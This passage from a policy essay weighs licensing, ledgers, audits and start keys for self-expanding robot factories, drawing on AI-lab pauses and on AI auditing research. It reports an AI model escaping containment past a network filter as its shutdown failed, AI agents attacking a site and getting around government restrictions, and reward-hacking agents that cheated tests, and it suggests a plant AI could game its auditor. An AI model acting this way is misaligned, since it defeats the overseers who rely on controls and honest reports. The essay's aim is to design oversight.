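With 1,600 hidden chips, it would take 18 days. The ceiling on training therefore depends on an accurate count of chips. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check what the declared chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare their snapshots with the developer's records. The equivalent for robots would be the audit trails in the Foresight Guidelines.

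No government has adopted the draft treaty or Shavit's system. Both would also have to account for the fact that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years a training run of 10^24 calculations would produce a model as good as one that previously needed nine times as many.

Chip accounting could help with factories too, because AI that directs robots needs chips. But a cap on training would not stop an operator from using an existing model to direct a million robots. Limiting the robots would require counting the chips that run finished models, including the small chips inside the robots, which manufacturers make in much larger numbers. A count that started with today's few chipmakers would also miss the chips made by a robot industry that eventually built its own chip plants.

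### OpenAI's pauses and its central halt system

OpenAI has stopped some of its own development at least twice in 2026. The first pause came after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. In August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

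The second pause followed a failed shutdown. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved, an expensive choice that suggests the pause was more than symbolic.

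OpenAI has since built a better switch, which *Control Room* describes as a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. It stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models also stop, on the same principle as the broadcast architecture for replicating machines.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to act. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, an alert could take 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 to check whether it was false before they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a faster procedure for one kind of emergency. Training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

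A robot plant would rarely need to be stopped so quickly. If it doubled every year, it would grow by less than 0.01 per cent in an hour. Stopping everything at once could also do damage, since the metal in an aluminium smelter's pots solidifies if the power stays off too long. An authority could usually achieve its purpose by preventing new robots from starting while furnaces cooled down safely.

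OpenAI also reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it to the public. This resembles a phased permit, and it covers internal use, which a release licence could miss. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. For now, the company both writes the documents and decides whether they are good enough.

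### Stopping a company that does not want to stop

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt its own growth, at considerable expense, and survive. They are much weaker evidence about enforcement, because OpenAI chose when to stop and resume. Each pause also lasted two weeks or less. A robot manufacturer that had to stop growing for years would lose far more and have a much stronger reason to hide a second plant.

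Companies may also hesitate to stop alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, but that agreement might be hard to reach. Altman later backed a call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Robot makers who agreed to limit production would be in an even weaker legal position, since cartels usually restrict output. A government could avoid this legal problem by imposing the limit itself. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

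Outsiders can also learn about problems late. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on an Australian government site that publishes health insurance statistics. The authorities heard about it in September, according to TechSpot. An alert could reach company staff within minutes, but an outside regulator would have had an oversight lag of about three months before it began to investigate.

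More access helps, but the company may still control what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

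That fear is reasonable, and a robot maker would have similar secrets, such as a cheaper way to make reducers. A law could let auditors give the full evidence to a regulator in confidence and publish a shorter version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given leading AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but under a voluntary agreement.

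## A budget, ledger, permit and audit for a hypothetical robot plant

A hypothetical plant has 10,000 robots that can double their number every year. Its operator has a licence to expand to 40,000, and an authority has to make sure that the plant grows no further without permission. The plant, the authority and the round numbers are invented to illustrate how the four instruments could work together and how an operator might get around them.

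Robots do nearly all the work in the hypothetical plant, unlike at UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, but the operator still buys reducers and control modules from outside firms.

### What the budget should limit

The authority could limit plants, energy, key parts or robots. Plants are the easiest to count, but one building can hold 1,000 robots or 50,000. Energy is easy to meter, but 40,000 robots drawing 500 watts each would use only 20 megawatts. An operator could free up that much by buying metal instead of melting it, so an energy limit would mostly restrict furnace use.

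A limit on key parts would work until the operator changed the design. The 30,000 extra robots would need 180,000 planetary reducers, at six each. But Denain and Rivière's figures imply that a four-legged robot needs only four. An operator with enough reducers for 10,000 humanoids could instead build 15,000 four-legged robots, and perhaps fit them with arms.

Charging a fee for each robot would be simpler than any of these limits, but it would probably do little. Binder calculates that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would not significantly slow an automated economy.

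That leaves a limit on the number of robots, which at least one regulator already sets. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) allowed Tesla to run up to 5,000 driverless taxis in the county around Las Vegas during its first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. The companies also need approval before they change where or how the cars operate. These limits apply to cars on the road in one county, not to how many a factory makes, but they show that a permit can cap the number of autonomous machines.

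The hypothetical limit covers every robot the operator controls, at any site, including those it keeps for its own use, which an exemption like the ozone treaty's for feedstocks would leave out. The limit also falls as the robots improve. If new software lets each robot do 25 per cent more work, the limit drops from 40,000 robots to 32,000.

This ceiling applies to each operator, so it addresses only the danger that one owner could grow faster than anyone can check. It does not limit the country's total. Fifty operators with the same licence could have two million robots between them. To limit the total, a government would need to set a national budget and divide it among companies, as the War Production Board divided steel.

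### Approving each doubling

The operator may grow to 20,000 robots under its first approval and needs a second approval to reach 40,000. Auditors check the ledger, and a separate licensing board decides whether to approve the next doubling. Separating them is useful because owners and politicians will put pressure on the board, and the auditors should be able to report bad news without deciding what happens next.

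California already approves autonomous vehicles in stages. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to use them commercially. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a structured argument that the vehicles are safe. The department can restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

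The robot plant's equivalent of test mileage would be a period of balanced accounts. The board could require six months in which the auditors had explained every significant gap in the ledger. Inspectors would also order unannounced shutdowns of the line and time them. A plant that took three days to stop at 20,000 robots should not get permission to expand to 40,000.

The operator would have to list the parts it still could not make and any it planned to start making. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes that robots should have only the capabilities their task requires, and that regulators should ask for a justification before a company adds more. Under this principle, an operator that wanted to make its own control modules would need a good reason, because the authority would lose an outside check on the plant's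 growth.

If the board approves, it releases start keys for the outside firm's control modules in batches of 1,000. When a robot breaks, the operator gets a replacement key only after an inspector confirms the failure, as inspectors once did with Iran's centrifuges.

### One year's ledger

During the first year, the plant makes 9,600 robots and receives 400 from another company. It ships 3,000 to customers and scraps 500. At the end of the year it should have:

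10,000 + 9,600 + 400 − 3,000 − 500 = 16,500 robots

The auditors count 16,320, which is 180 too few. Because every robot has its own code, they can list exactly which 180 are missing.

If the missing robots were at a hidden plant and doubled every year, they would match the 16,320 counted robots in six and a half years. They would pass 500 in about 18 months, so the authority has less time if it is concerned about a hidden plant of that size.

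Purchases of reducers give the auditors a second check. The operator bought 59,400 planetary reducers and ended the year with the same number in stock as it started with. Building 9,600 robots with six reducers each should have taken 57,600. The other 1,800 would be enough for 300 more robots.

These 300 robots would be on top of the missing 180, whose reducers the auditors have already counted. The two gaps are more worrying together, because a hidden plant with 180 robots and 1,800 reducers could grow to 480 robots in about 17 months before it needed another supplier.

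Scrap could make the problem worse. The 500 scrapped robots contained 3,000 planetary reducers, so the operator could strip them and build another 500 robots without buying more reducers. It could also have kept the old robots working and reported them as scrap. In the worst case, the operator has 980 hidden robots, which would grow to match the counted stock in about four years. Auditors should collect the reducers from scrapped robots.

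All these gaps may have innocent explanations. The plant ships about eight robots a day, so a three-week delay in recording shipments could account for most of the 180 missing robots. Others might be at a repair firm, or workers might have scrapped them without recording it. The extra reducers may have gone into repairs, since 1,800 is only about 2 per cent of the planetary reducers in the plant's working robots. An authority that treated every gap of this size as proof of a secret factory would probably be wrong most of the time.

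The auditors should therefore start with evidence that an honest operator could easily produce. They ask for the last recorded location of each missing robot and for the worn reducers that the repairs replaced. They also visit 60 of the 3,000 shipped robots, chosen at random. If 5 per cent of those robots were not where the operator said, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such robot.

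If the operator can't explain the gap within 30 days, the board stops releasing keys. Even if the plant sold no more robots, it would take about three and a half months to grow from 16,320 robots to 20,000, so the auditors can finish before the next approval is due.

The keys would prevent the operator from starting 300 secretly built robots unless it broke the lock. But the missing 180 robots were started legally and would keep working. Keys that expired every month would stop them, but would also let the authority, or a hacker who broke into its computers, shut down every robot in the country. It would be safer to let the authority cancel keys only for the particular robots that auditors could not find, and only with a judge's approval.

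### The same plant doubling every month

A one-month doubling time is much shorter than most estimates for robot plants, although Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for weekly doublings. If the hypothetical plant kept all its robots and doubled every month, it would reach 20,000 robots after one month and its limit of 40,000 after two. The table shows how much the plant could grow while officials completed each step, if nothing else stopped it.

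| Official step | Time taken | Growth with yearly doubling | Growth with monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing an order to stop | 7 days | 1.01 times | 1.2 times |
| Reporting a new robot | 20 working days | 1.05 times | 1.9 times |
| Reviewing a doubling | 60 days | 1.1 times | 3.9 times |
| Waiting for the next yearly count | 12 months | 2 times | 4,096 times |

The yearly audit fails first, because the missing 180 robots could multiply for 12 months before the next count. They would match the 16,320 counted robots after six and a half months. To stop them from passing 500, officials would have to find them and act within about 45 days.

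The ledger fails next, because the plant could almost double between making a robot and reporting it. Officials could fix this by requiring the production line to record each robot automatically. The permit review would be harder to speed up, since people need time to read evidence and hear objections. The permit would still limit the plant if it had to wait at 20,000 robots, but the owner would forgo nearly two doublings during a 60-day wait. That would be a large loss even for an honest owner, and it would give a dishonest one a strong reason to build elsewhere.

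The plant would need 60,000 planetary reducers in the first month, and that number would double every month. By the fourth month it would need 480,000, almost twice what the world makes in a month. To keep doubling, the plant would have to make its own reducers. Outside supply would then not limit its growth, and auditors could no longer use reducer purchases to check its ledger.

The keys would remain effective longest, because the plant cannot start new robots until somebody releases more keys. They would become ineffective once the operator could make control modules without the lock. An authority that expected growth this fast would have to prevent operators from making their own modules, because it would have only weeks to respond once they could.

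### Using AI to audit AI

Vermeer and colleagues point out that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them, and that audits and inspections might be hard to scale up. Simple automation can do some of the work. A short program can add up the ledger and stop releasing keys if the total is wrong. Cameras can count robots leaving the building, and a meter can show whether a supposedly idle line is drawing power.

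Other tasks need judgement, such as deciding whether 1,800 reducers went into repairs. AI could read every repair record in minutes, but it might make the same mistakes as the AI that runs the plant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model grades another, it marks wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader. An operator should therefore not be able to choose an AI auditor built by the company that developed the plant's AI.

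Adding more AI auditors helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes they were worth is:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. However many similar judges were added, n would never rise above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

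Auditing a factory is very different from judging sentences, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But their remaining mistakes may be harder for another model to catch, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable.

Probes, which read a model's internal signals instead of its answers, may slightly reduce the errors that models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs of models on the same claims and found that both models wrongly accepted 13.3 per cent of the false ones. With probes, this fell to 9.1 per cent. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

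Choosing a different developer's model for the audit is still sensible. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of errors in papers written by AI research agents, cites evidence that a different model can catch errors missed by a reviewer running on the same model as the writer. It also cites evidence that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence, so an authority should not pick a weak auditor merely because it comes from another company.

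The plant's AI might also learn to satisfy the auditor without keeping honest accounts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents were given programming problems with a faulty test and told not to cheat to pass it. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. An AI that keeps a plant's ledger could cheat in a similar way if it had evidence that any ledger that added up would pass. The auditor should therefore make some unannounced physical checks.

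The authority also needs to test its AI auditor on cases with known answers. Inspectors could hide 20 robots before a count and see whether the AI reported them missing. People should still count a randomly chosen part of the plant themselves, because two AI systems could agree on a wrong total.

### Growth in countries that allow it

Binder doubts that any of this would work for long. If one American state restricted robots, companies would build next door. If the United States gave up robots and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same argument about permits, and predicts that a country that waived them and grew as fast as possible would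 soon have most of the world's industry.

If a country started with a tenth of its rival's robots but doubled its stock every year, while the rival doubled its own every three years, it would overtake the rival in about five years. The country that gained this lead might not be a democracy. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could have an advantage in industrial growth, and might win the industrial race even after losing the race to build the most capable AI.

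The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a licence. Under a licence, the hypothetical operator can still quadruple its plant, so it would gain less by leaving. China's aluminium companies moved abroad slowly even after the government capped them at home. A new plant in a permissive country would also need robots and machine tools to get started. If exporters sold it only 100 robots, it would need 8.6 doublings to reach 40,000.

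Exporting countries are beginning to control some of this equipment. China will require licences to export certain legged robots from 29 December 2026, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026). The controls also cover joints made for those robots that produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of weight. Software for all types of legged robot is controlled too.

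But China designed these controls for another purpose. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) cites military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal as the reason, and says the government will approve applications that meet its requirements. The hardware rules mostly leave out two-legged robots. A country could also use such controls to protect its own lead, which would encourage others to make their own joints.

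An agreement between the main producers would be better than separate export controls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would preserve access to existing beneficial systems. A similar agreement on robots could let countries keep their existing plants and limit only very rapid growth. Without one, a country would probably abandon its ceiling within several years of another country starting to grow much faster. The ledger and audit could last longer because they cost little and do not slow honest operators.

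### The cost of waiting

If automated industry can bring the abundance that Binder expects, delaying it would mean that people who now lack housing, clean water and hospitals get them later, and some would die in the meantime.

Repeated reviews can greatly reduce a plant's output even if each one is short. A plant that doubled every year but had to wait two months at each doubling would complete 8.6 doublings in ten years instead of 10, leaving its output 63 per cent lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that slow permitting would bring major military disadvantages as well as economic ones.

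The board could avoid most of this delay by starting its review two months before the plant reached 20,000 robots, when it would have about 17,800. An operator with good accounts would then get its keys without stopping. Only operators that failed the review or kept poor records would have to wait.

A fixed ceiling sacrifices far more growth than a review, because it prevents every later doubling. The authority should therefore have to explain why the limit is 40,000 and reconsider it regularly. One argument for caution is that a society can resume growth after a pause but might never regain control of an industry after losing it. This argument has some force, but deaths during a pause are also irreversible. Whether a long pause is worthwhile depends on how likely a loss of control is, and an auditor can help estimate that only by finding out how well the controls work.

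### Abuse of the power to refuse

An authority that decides how fast companies grow could reward its friends. Tesla's permits in Nevada show how much may depend on an official's decision. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) describes an interim order of 27 July that allowed the company ten cars, confined to the Las Vegas Strip. On 20 August the same authority approved all 5,000. The initial limit may have been a routine precaution, but a company whose limit can rise 500-fold in less than four weeks has an obvious reason to lobby.

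Inspections can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. If an audit cost as much as inspecting one of Iran's nuclear facilities, it would take about 0.2 per cent of a large robot plant's sales, but nearly a fifth of the sales of a start-up that made 100 robots a year. Existing companies might support strict rules because those rules keep out competitors.

The law could reduce these dangers by specifying in advance what evidence a company needs, as California does with test miles. The board should decide by a deadline and publish its reasons, and companies should be able to appeal to a court. If the board misses the deadline, the plant should stay at its current size, but a judge should be able to order the board to decide. Otherwise officials could ruin a company by ignoring its application.

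None of this would restrain a government that controlled both the board and the courts, so the keys should only allow new robots to start and should never let officials direct robots that are already working. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an enemy. A central system that could command every robot would attract foreign hackers, as well as a government that wanted to use the robots against its own citizens.

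### Starting the rules at a threshold

The simplest objection is that nobody needs such an authority yet. Today's robot plants still depend on people and suppliers, and ordinary laws on safety, pollution and planning already apply to them. Vermeer and colleagues think existing good practice, if companies applied it properly, could deal with the risks of most robots. They also find few, if any, broad restrictions that would not harm economic competitiveness.

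Floridi and Mökander (2025) argue that existing rules are not enough, because standards for industrial robots and laws on driverless vehicles do not cover the full range of risks from AI in physical machines. But most of their concerns, such as surveillance and physical harm, have little to do with self-expanding factories. As long as closure is low, the case for licensing growth is weak.

A government could pass the law now and have its stricter parts apply only once plants cross certain thresholds. The thresholds below are illustrative. An operator that met any condition in a row would be subject to that row's rules.

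| Condition | Rules that begin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 robots working to make robots | Registration and a yearly ledger |
| Robots do half the work behind each new robot, or the operator makes its own reducers | Outside audits and checks on scrap |
| More than 10,000 robots that double within 18 months, or the operator makes its own control modules | A ceiling, start keys and approval for each doubling |

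A small company would have to keep at most a simple ledger, which partly addresses the worry about start-ups. The Liuzhou plant would probably not meet any of these conditions today. The company could also see in advance which decisions would bring stricter rules.

Operators would try to stay just below each threshold. An operator with 999 robots at each of ten sites would escape registration unless the law counted the sites together, which is the usual problem of project splitting. China's export rules guard against threshold evasion by requiring exporters to declare robots that come close to the limits and list their specifications. Customs officers can hold a shipment if they doubt the declaration. A similar rule could require an operator with 800 robots to report its plans.

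Some thresholds would be hard to measure. The share of work that robots do depends on whether officials count mining and chipmaking as well as assembly, so the law would have to specify how to calculate it. Whether an operator makes its own reducers is much easier to check, because an inspector can look for the grinding machines.

The authority must also have its staff and powers before a plant reaches the threshold. If hiring and rule-making began only when a plant crossed 10,000 robots and took two years, a plant that doubled every year would reach 40,000 before anyone could refuse it permission. Vermeer and colleagues similarly urge governments to begin designing such institutions now, because it will probably be too late once the technology has arrived. A small office could practise by balancing the ledgers of today's robot factories, where operators could explain most gaps by telephone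 and a mistake would do little harm.
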